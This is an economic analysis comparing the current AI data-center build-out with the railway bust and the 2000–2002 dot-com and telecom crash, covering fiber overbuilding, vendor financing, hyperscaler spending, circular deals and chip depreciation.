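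These cases are less useful than the British one for testing whether investment can fall while revenue grows, because the whole economy shrank, which reduced traffic. They do show how much worse a fall in investment becomes when the builders owe fixed payments. Most of the bankrupt railroads kept running trains, so the owners and lenders bore the loss.

### Did the technology keep improving?

In Britain, rail service spread fastest just after spending peaked. Companies opened 1,400 miles of line in 1848, when investment was already falling, and the network grew by 86 percent between 1847 and 1852. More people could travel, and more cheaply, but this was mainly diffusion of an existing technology. Lower fares also reflected competition more than better engines. In 1850, trains travelled at about 23 miles an hour on major routes and 18 on minor ones, measured by straight-line distance, so the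 newer branch lines were often slower than the old trunk lines.

American freight charges are better evidence of progress. Railroads charged an average of nearly 2 cents per ton-mile in 1870, about 1.2 cents in 1880, 0.9 in 1890 and 0.7 in 1900, so the price kept falling through both busts. Prices in general were falling for much of this period, and competition forced some of the cuts. But railroads were also replacing iron rails with steel ones, which could carry heavier engines and longer trains. Improving existing routes in this way took far less money than building new lines. The fall in construction therefore slowed the spread of railways to new places but did not stop progress in moving freight.

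### How far railways resemble AI

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, call comparisons with earlier technology booms useful but dangerous, and note that AI differs from railroads in its supply chain and in how it earns money. The difference most favorable to AI is its faster growth. Railway revenue grew by 12 percent in the year spending peaked, while the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. A company growing that fast can recover from heavy overbuilding within a year or two if the growth continues. But the railways failed because growth fell short of expectations, and AI builders also expect much more revenue than they have.

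How long the assets last matters just as much. Trains still use embankments and tunnels built in the 1840s, though the rails and engines wore out much sooner. An AI chip has only a few years to earn back its price. Suppose an investor spends £100 and earns 2.5 percent a year after running costs, as in the railway example. On a railway this is a poor return, but the investor still owns the line and can wait for traffic to grow. On chips that last five years, the investor recovers £12.50 and loses the rest.

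Short equipment lives also change what happens to investment after a bust. By 1852 British companies had put about £269 million into their railways, and they were spending £9.7 million a year, less than 4 percent of that sum, while the network still grew. If everything had to be replaced every five years, they would have needed to spend about £54 million a year to maintain capacity, more than in the peak year of the boom and over three times their revenue. They could not have paid that, and much of the network would have disappeared. If customers do not pay enough to replace AI chips, an AI bust would leave mainly buildings and power connections, less than the railway bust left behind. The way companies write down chips in their accounts does not change how long the chips can earn money.

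AI chips are much easier to put to another use than railway track. A railway to a small market town could serve only that town, so a mistake about its traffic was permanent. The owner of a data center can rent its chips to a different customer, or switch them from training models to running them. This protects AI companies against building for the wrong customer, but not against building too much in total.

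The same flexibility exposes owners of compute to more competition than railways faced. Campbell and Turner found that in 1850 a passenger travelling less than ten miles usually had no sensible alternative to the local line, because the best substitute route was typically more than ten times as long. Railways therefore kept some local monopolies even in the bust. For many kinds of work, a data center competes with others hundreds of miles away, so a glut in one place can lower prices elsewhere.

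## The dot-com and telecom crash of 2000–2002

The crash of 2000–2002 combined two busts with different causes. Investors first abandoned the dot-coms, young companies that sold goods and services over the internet and had mostly never made a profit. About a year later, the companies that had laid fiber-optic cable to carry internet traffic began to fail. Their technology worked and traffic was roughly doubling every year, but they had built far more capacity than they could sell.

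### The internet companies

The Nasdaq, an American share index dominated by technology companies, nearly doubled in 1999 and closed at 5,049 on March 10, 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen 78 percent. Hecht notes in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that it did not reach 5,000 again until 2015.

Venture capital, the money that specialist funds put into young companies, fell about as far. The table compares it with three measures of internet use. The venture figures come from the National Venture Capital Association and cover all industries, the retail figures come from the Census Bureau, and Amazon's revenue comes from its annual reports, all in billions of dollars. The traffic figures are estimates from Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, in terabytes a month on US backbones, the long-distance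 links of the internet.

| Year | Venture investment | Online retail sales | Amazon's revenue | Backbone traffic each December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 105 | 28 | 2.8 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2001 | 41 | 34 | 3.1 | 40,000–70,000 |
| 2002 | 22 | 45 | 3.9 | 80,000–140,000 |
| 2003 | 20 | 58 | 5.3 | |

Venture investment fell by about 80 percent in three years, while online sales doubled. The fall returned funding to roughly its 1998 level, before the rush. Funding did not pass its 2000 level until 2018, even without adjusting for inflation.

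Much of the lost money had gone to companies that could not have covered their costs from revenue at any size. Wildeford cites Pets.com, which spent $300 million in 268 days and sold its products at a loss, and the grocery service Webvan, which raised $800 million before it had one profitable market. Suppose a shop sells a bag of dog food for $10 and pays $12 to buy and deliver it. It loses $2 million on a million bags and $20 million on ten million. The more it sells, the more money it needs from new investors, so it fails soon after they stop buying shares.

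Amazon was in a better position. In 2000 it kept about 24 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the goods and their delivery. But warehouses, technology, advertising, write-offs and interest cost far more than that, and it lost $1.4 billion. Its shares fell more than 90 percent from their peak. Amazon survived partly because it had sold a large bond issue in February 2000, weeks before the market began to fall, and it made its first full-year profit in 2003. Its revenue never fell, though growth dropped from 68 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2001.

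### How the network builders misjudged traffic

In the late 1990s, analysts and officials kept repeating that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than twelvefold a year. Hecht thinks this may briefly have been true in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reproduces Odlyzko's data, in which traffic grew 100-fold over those two years. Growth then slowed to about 100 percent a year, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, a rate he still considered unprecedented.

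The false figure was poorly sourced. Odlyzko's *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list of network engineers, quotes a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998 that credited the figure to UUNET, the internet subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) reports that the paper's citation for the claim was a telephone interview with someone at a market research firm.

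Simple arithmetic would have exposed the exaggerated claims about internet growth. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer said that usage had doubled every three months for five years, which is 20 doublings, or a million-fold increase. Odlyzko estimated growth of between 1,200-fold and 2,100-fold over the six years to December 2000. UUNET's chief scientist said his network had consistently grown tenfold a year, but his own slides showed sevenfold growth. Odlyzko calculated that if the tenfold claim were true, UUNET's whole national network in mid-1994 would have amounted to about 2,000 miles of the ordinary line that a single office might lease.

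Some people in the industry had more accurate traffic figures. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who was then at the telephone company MCI, wrote in a November 1997 email, posted on a page at Columbia University, that traffic on MCI's backbone was growing 100 percent a year. Early in 1998 Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, reported that its internet traffic had also only doubled in a year. Few people took notice. Hecht adds that AT&T, while it was a monopoly, had published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve new lines. Once it had competitors, carriers treated such figures as trade secrets, and none of them knew the total.

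The same Columbia page includes a serious competing estimate from Roberts, who measured traffic in the core of the network and found it quadrupling each year. If he was right, traffic was growing faster than Odlyzko estimated, but still at less than a third of the advertised rate.

The builders also applied the internet's supposed growth to the whole long-distance network, most of which carried telephone calls and private business lines. Odlyzko's figures for the end of 1997 show how much this mattered. The last column extends each growth rate over four years, with the whole 1997 network set at 100.

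| Use | Share of bandwidth, 1997 | Growth per year | Size in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other business data | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Demand should therefore have risen about fourfold, and Odlyzko says it did. If the internet portion of demand alone had doubled every 100 days, total demand would have risen about 2,500-fold. Anyone who believed that figure would have thought the industry was building too little.

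### How much fiber sat idle

Between 1997 and 2001, carriers increased the length of long-distance fiber in the United States fivefold. Over the same period, engineers multiplied the capacity of each fiber by about 100 by sending a separate stream of data on each of many colors of light, a method called wavelength-division multiplexing. Potential capacity rose about 500-fold, while demand rose fourfold.

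Even if the networks had been completely full in 1997, demand in 2001 would have used less than 1 percent of what the fiber could carry. This figure overstates the waste, because carriers had attached lasers to only some of their fibers and could add the rest of the equipment later. Press estimates at the time usually put the share of long-distance fiber in use in single digits. According to Odlyzko, the largest internet route in mid-2002, between New York and Washington, had a capacity of about 140 gigabits a second, while good equipment could send 800 through a single fiber.

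Laser Focus World reports that nobody could give an exact figure because telephone and internet traffic ran on separate systems. For the same reason, some calls from Boston to London failed to connect despite the fiber glut. The glut was mostly in long-distance fiber. *Growth in the "New Economy"* finds that total US fiber mileage grew more slowly at the end of the 1990s (18 percent a year) than at the beginning (25 percent), because local telephone companies, which owned about two-thirds of it, were adding fiber more slowly.

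Technical progress caused more of the glut than construction did, since it multiplied capacity by 100, while construction multiplied it by only five. It also drove down the price of carrying data. Odlyzko estimated in late 2002 that buying transport for all the traffic on US internet backbones would cost roughly $2 billion a year. The traffic averaged about 300 gigabits per second, so buyers who filled their lines to 30 percent would need about 1,000 gigabits per second of capacity, at $150 a month for each megabit per second.

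The builders had borrowed as if the market were many times larger. Wildeford puts the telecom industry's capital spending at $600 billion from 1997 to 2001. Hecht reports that a speaker at an industry forum in March 2001 counted about $250 billion in dubious loans for new fiber. At 8 percent, the interest would be $20 billion a year, more than the $15 billion a year that Odlyzko thought American organizations spent on all their internet connections. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the loans may have paid for cable abroad and the fiber also carried telephone calls. TaoSecurity reports that Odlyzko estimated the waste at $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere.

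The telecom bust came later than the dot-com bust. Attendance at the optical industry's main conference more than doubled to 37,806 in March 2001, a year after the Nasdaq's peak, although some exhibitors had no identifiable product. Attendance held up in 2002, when many visitors were looking for jobs, and fell to 15,023 in 2003. By then Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, had gone bankrupt with $12 billion of debt. WorldCom had followed in July 2002, after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion. US telephone, cable and wireless companies roughly halved their yearly capital spending between 2000 and 2003. Internet traffic doubled again in 2002, but Odlyzko wrote at the end of that year that the capital markets were closed to telecom.

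### Loans from equipment makers

Network equipment makers financed some of the demand for their own products by lending money to new carriers, which had little revenue and found it hard to borrow from banks. This practice is called vendor financing. Lucent, once AT&T's equipment division, had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by late 2000, though customers had drawn only part of it. Its Canadian rival Nortel had a similar but smaller program.

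Suppose an equipment maker sells $100 million of equipment a year to customers who pay from their own income. The next year it also lends a new carrier $50 million, which the carrier spends on the maker's equipment. The maker reports sales of $150 million, up 50 percent, but $50 million of that is its own cash coming back. If the carrier fails, the maker writes off the loan and its reported sales fall by a third, back to $100 million, even though no established customer has bought less.

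The loans can mislead anyone who judges demand by sales. The maker's suppliers see orders rising by half and expand their factories. Rival carriers see a competitor building and build faster. Investors pay more for the maker's shares, which helps it raise money and lend again. None of this requires fraud, and loans that are repaid do no harm. But the borrowers all depend on the same forecast, so if it is wrong they default together.

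In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that connected office buildings to the internet by radio. Lucent refused to advance more money in April 2001, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Nortel's revenue fell by about two-thirds between 2000 and 2002, more than vendor loans alone could explain. Established carriers also cut their orders, and the slump spread to the equipment makers' suppliers, including chipmakers, whose worldwide sales fell by about a third in 2001. Nvidia has also put money into a customer, OpenAI, which raises the question of how much of today's demand for AI chips depends on outside money.

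### Optical technology before and after the crash

The steady-revenue claim also assumes that investment leads to further progress. Optical communication can be used to test this, with progress measured by how much data a commercial system could send through one fiber, in terabits (thousands of gigabits) per second.

| Date | Commercial system | Capacity of one fiber |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | 8 wavelengths of 2.5 gigabits | 0.02 |
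| 2002 | 80 wavelengths of 10 gigabits | 0.8 |
| 2013 | about 100 wavelengths of up to 200 gigabits | nearly 20 |
| 2016 | a wider range of wavelengths | up to 70 |

The first row comes from *Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, the second from Odlyzko, the third from Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015), and the last from a review by Peter Winzer, an optical engineer at Bell Labs. Winzer says that commercial systems doubled in capacity every year for about five years during the boom. That fits the table, because five doublings of 0.02 make 0.64. From 2002 to 2013 capacity grew 25-fold, or about 34 percent a year. A forecaster who assumed it would keep doubling every year over that period would have predicted a 2,048-fold increase, about 80 times the actual growth.

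Fiber construction also slowed. According to Winzer's figures, the world's installed fiber grew 30 percent a year before 2000 and 15 percent a year afterward. George Gilder, the technology writer who opened the optical conference in the week of the Nasdaq's peak, had predicted that total bandwidth would triple every year for 25 years. More fiber and better equipment together raised potential capacity by about 54 percent a year.

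The slowdown may have happened because the money ran out. Tkach (2010), in *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond*, confirms that interest and investment in long-distance optical technology declined after the crash, mainly because carriers already had enormous capacity. A system installed early in the decade could carry about as much as the network's total traffic, so a better one had few buyers. We cannot tell from this evidence whether the slowdown came from a shortage of money or a shortage of need, because the glut caused both.

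Physical limits are another candidate. A fiber has a maximum data rate, called the Shannon limit, which depends on the range of wavelengths available and the ratio of signal strength to noise. Winzer explains that doubling the data carried at each wavelength means squaring that ratio, so a ratio of 316 would have to rise to about 100,000. Engineers cannot simply turn up the lasers, because intense light distorts its own signal in the glass.

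But this limit became a serious obstacle only about a decade after the crash. *Optical networking beyond WDM* (2012) reports that research had slowed markedly as experiments came within a factor of two of the limit. In 2002 commercial systems still had room for at least a 25-fold improvement, since they later achieved that.

Engineers also faced a technical obstacle around the time of the crash. Most of the boom's growth in capacity had come from adding wavelengths, but optical amplifiers work over only a limited range of them. To fit more data into that range, receivers had to measure the full light wave instead of just its brightness. Researchers had studied this technique in the 1980s and dropped it, and it became practical in the 2000s, when digital chips were fast enough to process the signal. Some slowdown was therefore likely even if funding had held up, because the next large gain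 depended on progress in the chip industry.

Not everyone in the field sees a slowdown. In Gazettabyte's *Optical transmission's era of rapid capacity growth*, Kim Roberts of the equipment maker Ciena describes 1995 to 2006 as one period of gradual increase, with faster growth only afterward. The disagreement probably comes partly from measuring different things. The speed of a single wavelength rose steadily by about 20 percent a year, according to Optics & Photonics News, while the number of wavelengths jumped during the boom. Roberts also works for a company that sells the later generation of equipment.

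The crash and the end of an easy source of gains probably both contributed to slower progress, but progress never stopped. Users hardly noticed, because there was already enough idle capacity to carry the growing traffic. US backbone traffic grew about 54 percent a year between 2002 and 2006, based on the midpoints of the ranges in Wikipedia's *Internet traffic*. Traffic had to grow 125-fold to close the gap between capacity and traffic that opened between 1997 and 2001. At 60 percent a year, the typical rate given in Optics & Photonics News, that would take about ten years if no one added capacity. Tkach reported in 2010 that the systems installed early in the decade were becoming full.

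### Earning money on each sale

Wildeford replies to the dot-com comparison that AI companies have reasonable unit economics, meaning that each sale brings in more than it costs to supply. OpenAI has a margin of about a third, while Pets.com never made more on its sales than they cost to supply. This difference weakens the comparison with Pets.com and makes an AI company less likely to collapse suddenly.

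This argument is much weaker against the comparison with telecom, because network owners also earned money on each sale. Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more data costs very little. Suppose a carrier borrows $1 billion at 10 percent to build a network that costs $20 million a year to run, and expects annual revenue of $200 million. If prices collapse and revenue falls to $60 million, the carrier still has $40 million, or two-thirds of its revenue, after running costs, but it owes $100 million a year in interest.

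Bankruptcy does not remove the capacity either. If a new owner buys the network for $300 million, $40 million a year is a 13 percent return, so the new owner can stay in business at prices that bankrupted the old one. Something like this happened to Global Crossing. A Singaporean company bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, and Global Crossing kept selling bandwidth in competition with carriers that still had their old debts.

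Wildeford accepts much of this. He thinks an AI bust, if it comes, would be an infrastructure bust, and that the telecom parallel has "more validity" than the one with railways. He responds that AI chips can do many kinds of work and that customers are waiting for them. The second point is his best because it describes something observable, whereas telecom's shortage was largely a forecast. In 1998 the Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman wrote that bandwidth would be "chronically scarce" and that capacity creates its own demand. Anthropic, by contrast, ran short of compute in 2026. Still, a shortage today is weak evidence of demand in two or three years, when the data centers that companies are now ordering will open.

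Wang and Chen suggest judging each layer of the AI industry separately, and the two busts of 2000–2002 support that approach. They see bubble-like pricing in application companies with thin profits, which resemble the dot-coms, and in speculative data center projects, which resemble the fiber carriers. They consider the valuations of the largest AI infrastructure suppliers much better supported, because those companies have high margins and real revenue. But Cisco, the leading maker of equipment for directing internet traffic, was also highly profitable in 2000, and its shares lost more than 80 percent of their value. Its earnings depended on customers who were spending investors' money.

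## How the current AI build-out is paid for

AI customers pay for only a small part of the AI build-out. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the four largest hyperscalers (the companies with the biggest networks of data centers), had $210 billion in capital spending. Most of the $210 billion came from older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and ordinary cloud services. Those businesses used to cover all the spending, but in the third quarter three of the four companies spent more cash than their operations brought in.

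### What the hyperscalers spend

The table is in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 220 | 78.7 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
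| Microsoft | 118 | 170 | 45.2 | +18.6 |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 | 34.9 | −2.1 |
| Total | 409 | 720–740 | 210.2 | −26.1 |

The plans and third-quarter spending figures come from Fitzgerald (2026), who tracks the companies' results in *Follow the CAPEX*. The free cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Amazon's 2025 figure is from D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and the other 2025 figures are from the companies' own reports. Only some of the spending figures include leased equipment, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

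The four companies plan to spend almost 80 percent more in 2026 than in 2025. They have not given investors figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion, and 王 cites an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion.

Amazon's finances changed fastest. In 2025, its operations brought in $139.5 billion, and it had $11.2 billion left after capital spending. In the year to September 2026, operations brought in $168.3 billion, but capital spending exceeded that by $42.4 billion, or about 25% (Amazon, 2026). The four hyperscalers together still had $62 billion left in that year, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's surplus and the better quarters of late 2025 outweighed the recent shortfalls.

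王 also reports that the credit rating company S&P Global Ratings expects six big builders (these four, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. A few years of negative cash flow need not mean that the investment is failing, since a data center's owner pays for it at the start and earns the money back later. Some of the shortfall was also temporary, because Alphabet paid a European fine of $5.2 billion during the quarter and bought a stock of its own AI chips to sell to customers.

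Capital spending figures leave out what the companies have promised to buy later. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Together these are about five times its capital spending for 2026. Outside investors are also paying for buildings that hyperscalers will use. Meta owns 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are together expected to cost $41 billion, so its partners must provide about $33 billion. Meta will rent the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. This keeps most of the cost out of Meta's capital spending today but commits the company to years of rent.

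### What AI customers contribute

The cloud companies do not publish comparable figures for AI revenue, so the growth of their cloud businesses is the best available substitute. In the third quarter, revenue rose 39 percent to $46.0 billion at Amazon's AWS, 48 percent to $33.2 billion at Microsoft's Azure, and 103 percent to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud. Their combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier. Before subtracting the cost of power and staff, that increase equaled 22 percent of their parent companies' $175 billion in capital spending that quarter.

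This comparison is rough. It counts growth in ordinary cloud services as AI revenue, and part of Google's growth came from selling chips. It also leaves out the AI revenue that the companies already had a year ago, and what Meta earns from using AI to improve its advertising.

A growing business does not normally pay for new capacity out of current sales, so the ratio matters less than what the capacity will earn. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 40 percent a year would raise its yearly revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion, an increase of $177 billion. Amazon will spend at least $440 billion in 2026 and 2027 combined, and AWS received about two-thirds of the spending in the third quarter. If that share holds, Amazon will invest about $1.60 in AWS for each extra dollar of yearly revenue. If AWS grows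 by 20 percent a year instead, its revenue will increase by only $81 billion, and Amazon will have invested about $3.50 for each extra dollar. The investment could therefore look sensible at 40 percent growth and reckless at 20 percent, although AWS would be growing quickly in both cases.

The best evidence of demand comes from customers who pay for AI out of their own sales rather than with AI investors' money. Amazon reports that the 500 largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as a year earlier, though it does not say how small the starting figure was. D'Innocenzio quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and "customers are gobbling it up."

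By early December, some AI servers were unsold and rental rates were falling, which raised questions about demand for Nvidia's chips, according to The Information, a technology news site.

### One dollar through a circular deal

Some of the AI industry's revenue comes from customers spending money that the seller invested in them. *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation* (Tangermann, 2026) describes large technology companies that invest in smaller AI firms, which use the money to buy services from their investors.

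Suppose that a chipmaker buys $1 of new shares in an AI lab.

1. The lab pays the $1 to a cloud company for compute.
2. The cloud company spends 50 cents on the chipmaker's chips. The other 50 cents covers buildings, power, staff and profit.
3. The chips cost the chipmaker 15 cents to make, so it reports sales of 50 cents and a gross profit of 35 cents.

The chipmaker now has 65 cents less cash than before, but its accounts show higher sales and profit and $1 of shares in the lab. If another investor then buys shares in the lab at twice the price, the chipmaker can report a further gain of $1. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both the $1 it invested and the sales.

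A cloud company's accounts look even better when it invests in the AI lab itself. It pays the lab $1 for shares, and the lab pays the $1 back for compute, which counts as revenue. Accountants treat the share purchase as an investment, so it does not reduce free cash flow, while the lab's payment increases it. If the cloud company had instead let the lab use $1 of compute in exchange for shares, the same resources would have changed hands, but free cash flow would have been $1 lower.

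Amazon sells compute to Anthropic and owns part of the company. Amazon reported that its pre-tax profit for the first quarter of 2026 included a $16.8 billion gain on that stake. In the second quarter, its other income came mostly from the stake and reached $53.4 billion, almost twice its operating income of $27.5 billion. These gains are real if Anthropic's shares keep their value, but Amazon cannot use them to pay for data centers until it sells the shares or borrows against them.

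Nvidia supports its customers with guarantees as well as cash. Minevich (2026) reports in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on a data center campus in Ohio built for OpenAI. Nvidia pays nothing while OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could owe the rent just as it lost one of its biggest buyers. Something similar happened to Lucent, whose loans to new telephone carriers went bad when its own sales fell. Nvidia could bear the loss much more easily than Lucent could. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in one quarter of early 2026, according to Wang and Chen, so the whole guarantee equals about four months of sales.

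### What would disappear if funding stopped

A circular payment can still reflect real demand. If the lab uses the compute to answer questions from customers who pay enough to cover its cost, the lab could have bought the compute without the investment. The accounts of the two largest labs give a rough measure of how much of their spending depends on outside money.

In the third quarter, customers covered 97 percent of Anthropic's operating costs of about $17.6 billion, but only 43 percent of OpenAI's $23.5 billion. Customers covered about two-thirds of the two companies' combined costs, leaving $14 billion for investors to cover. The $14 billion overstates how much cash the companies needed, because OpenAI's costs include shares that it gives to staff.

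If investors stopped funding the labs, part of that $14 billion a quarter would be at risk first. The full amount equals about 7 percent of the hyperscalers' capital spending, and they could absorb a loss of that size. Orders for later years are a bigger risk because hyperscalers build data centers to fulfill them. Microsoft's commercial customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, and AWS has a backlog of $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Both totals include orders from ordinary businesses and AI labs. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its backlog, which was then $625 billion.

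OpenAI can honor contracts of that size only if its plans work out. In a July presentation to investors, it projected that it would spend $856 billion on compute and burn $278 billion in cash through 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Even under its own plan, OpenAI needs outside money equal to about a third of its compute bill. The plan also assumes that revenue will grow roughly tenfold (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). A fall in funding would directly reduce its orders for compute. So would slower sales, which would probably also make investors less willing to provide money.

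### OpenAI's cash and Anthropic's share sale

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It burned $8 billion in 2025, and in February it had forecast $25 billion for 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, but spending then rose quickly, mainly because of compute contracts and the development of hardware, including OpenAI's own AI chip.

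The expected compute bill has risen as well. In February, OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion. By July, it had raised its infrastructure budget by 25 percent to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI flambe* (Rochefort, 2026), while the figure in that month's presentation was $856 billion. All three figures run to 2030, but the two from July may cover different things.

A source familiar with the company's finances told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, and at that rate the money would last about three years. But that forecast depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion in 2027, and the run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and costs did not change, OpenAI would burn $95 billion in the year, and its money would last about 16 months. If it saved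 50 cents in running costs for each dollar of missing sales, it would burn $67.5 billion, and the money would last almost two years. OpenAI is therefore in no immediate danger, but it will need more money from investors well before 2030. Under its July plan, it would burn at least $230 billion after 2026, about $100 billion more than it has.

Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI cut its fundraising target and its target valuation, and in early December it was still trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has given investors more time. The main rating agencies have not rated its credit, which makes borrowing expensive. It plans to go public in 2027, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves quickly.

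On November 19, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. Dina, citing the Financial Times, puts the total at more than $100 billion, so the $81 billion appears to be only the base offering. The $81 billion alone is more than twice the $33 billion that Anthropic earned from customers in the first nine months of the year. Reports of the share price since then conflict. Dina put the company's value in early December at $1.4 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion at which it listed, while Forlini reported that the shares were 45 percent above the offer price on December 4.

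Anthropic needed the $81 billion it raised mainly to grow, since its third-quarter cash flow was already positive by $2.6 billion, according to 杨. Investors supplied that money to a lab whose revenue nearly covers its costs, but hesitated to supply a quarter as much to a lab whose revenue falls further short. Revenue therefore pays some of the bills for AI investment directly and makes investors willing to pay the rest. The second effect is larger at present, and it can reverse after one or two disappointing quarters.

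### Borrowing

Minevich cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that companies will issue nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure. Some of that debt replaces older loans or pays for later years, so not all of it pays for this year's construction.

Lenders treat the borrowers very differently. Microsoft can still pay for its data centers from its own income, and its strong October results widened the gap with rivals that need the capital markets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of Nvidia chips, has no older business to support it. In October the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent, usually a sign of distress.

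The 16 percent yield on CoreWeave's bonds is roughly what the company would pay on new ones. The interest on the existing bonds was fixed when it sold them. A year's interest on $1 billion is $60 million at 6 percent and $160 million at 16 percent, so a project that made sense at the lower rate may lose money at the higher one. Reuters reported a nearly 63 percent chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. Analysts usually work out such odds from the price of insuring the debt, and insurers charge more than the losses they expect, so the true chance is probably lower. CoreWeave's chief executive told employees that its signed contracts were more than enough to support its debts. The yield rose even though Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and has agreed to buy its unsold capacity through 2032.

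Central banks worry mainly about losses spreading from AI companies to their lenders. In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years. It expected outside money, mostly debt, to pay for about half, and warned that if share prices fell sharply, losses on the loans could threaten the wider financial system. The Bank for International Settlements, whose members are central banks, raised similar concerns in June 2026 about commitments growing faster than earnings. The US Federal Reserve was also raising interest rates in the autumn of 2026 to reduce inflation, which made borrowing more expensive for every builder.

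### Three years or six for a chip

When a company buys a chip, its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use it. This yearly cost is called depreciation. Wang and Chen include it in a simple test of whether AI investment pays. The AI revenue of a year must at least equal

capital spending ÷ L + running costs + r × K

where L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital invested and r is the yearly return that investors require. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips, pays $12 billion a year to run them and owes its investors 10 percent a year. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

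| Yearly cost | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 |
| Running costs | 12 | 12 |
| Return to investors | 6 | 6 |
| Revenue needed | 28 | 38 |

If the chips bring in $30 billion a year, the investment passes the test with a six-year life and fails with a three-year life. The choice of period does not change the cash spent, because the company pays the $60 billion at the start. But if the company assumes six years and the chips stop earning after three, for three years it reports a profit of $8 billion a year before paying its investors, and then it must write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

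Alphabet assumes that its servers and networking equipment, which make up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure, last six years. If that share holds, its 2026 plan includes about $130 billion of this equipment. Depreciation would be about $22 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years and about $43 billion a year if it lasts three. The difference is about half of what Google Cloud currently earns in a year, although part of the equipment serves Google's other products.

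The right depreciation period for a chip depends partly on the market. While compute is scarce, customers will pay for old chips, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it bought capacity at short notice. In a glut, customers can choose newer chips that do more work for the same electricity, so the old ones lose their value sooner. A chip can also age before it brings in any revenue. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned in 2025 that the company might have chips in storage that it could not plug in (Khanna, 2026, *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*).

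The research firm Gartner calculates that the owners of AI data centers together need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending, their financing costs and a 12 percent return (Ma, 2026, *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*). Spread over five years, that is $1.7 trillion a year, about four times what AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together now earn from all their customers.

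### A verdict of localized bubbles

Wang and Chen ask whether AI is in a bubble, meaning that prices exceed what future profits can reasonably justify. They propose five checks for each layer of the industry, from chips to applications:

1. How much does a company's value depend on AI?
2. How does its price compare with an estimate of its future profits?
3. Is the price rising explosively, at a rate that itself keeps growing?
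4. How strong are the signs of hype, such as excited news coverage and a rush to sell new shares?
5. Can the capital spending pay for itself, according to the formula above?

They use several checks because each can mislead. An explosive rise in price may reflect a similar rise in profits, and small changes in assumptions can greatly change an estimate of future profits. They conclude, as of May 2026, that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some layers. They propose the statistical tests for later work and base this conclusion on a review of published evidence, so it is an informed judgment, not a measurement.

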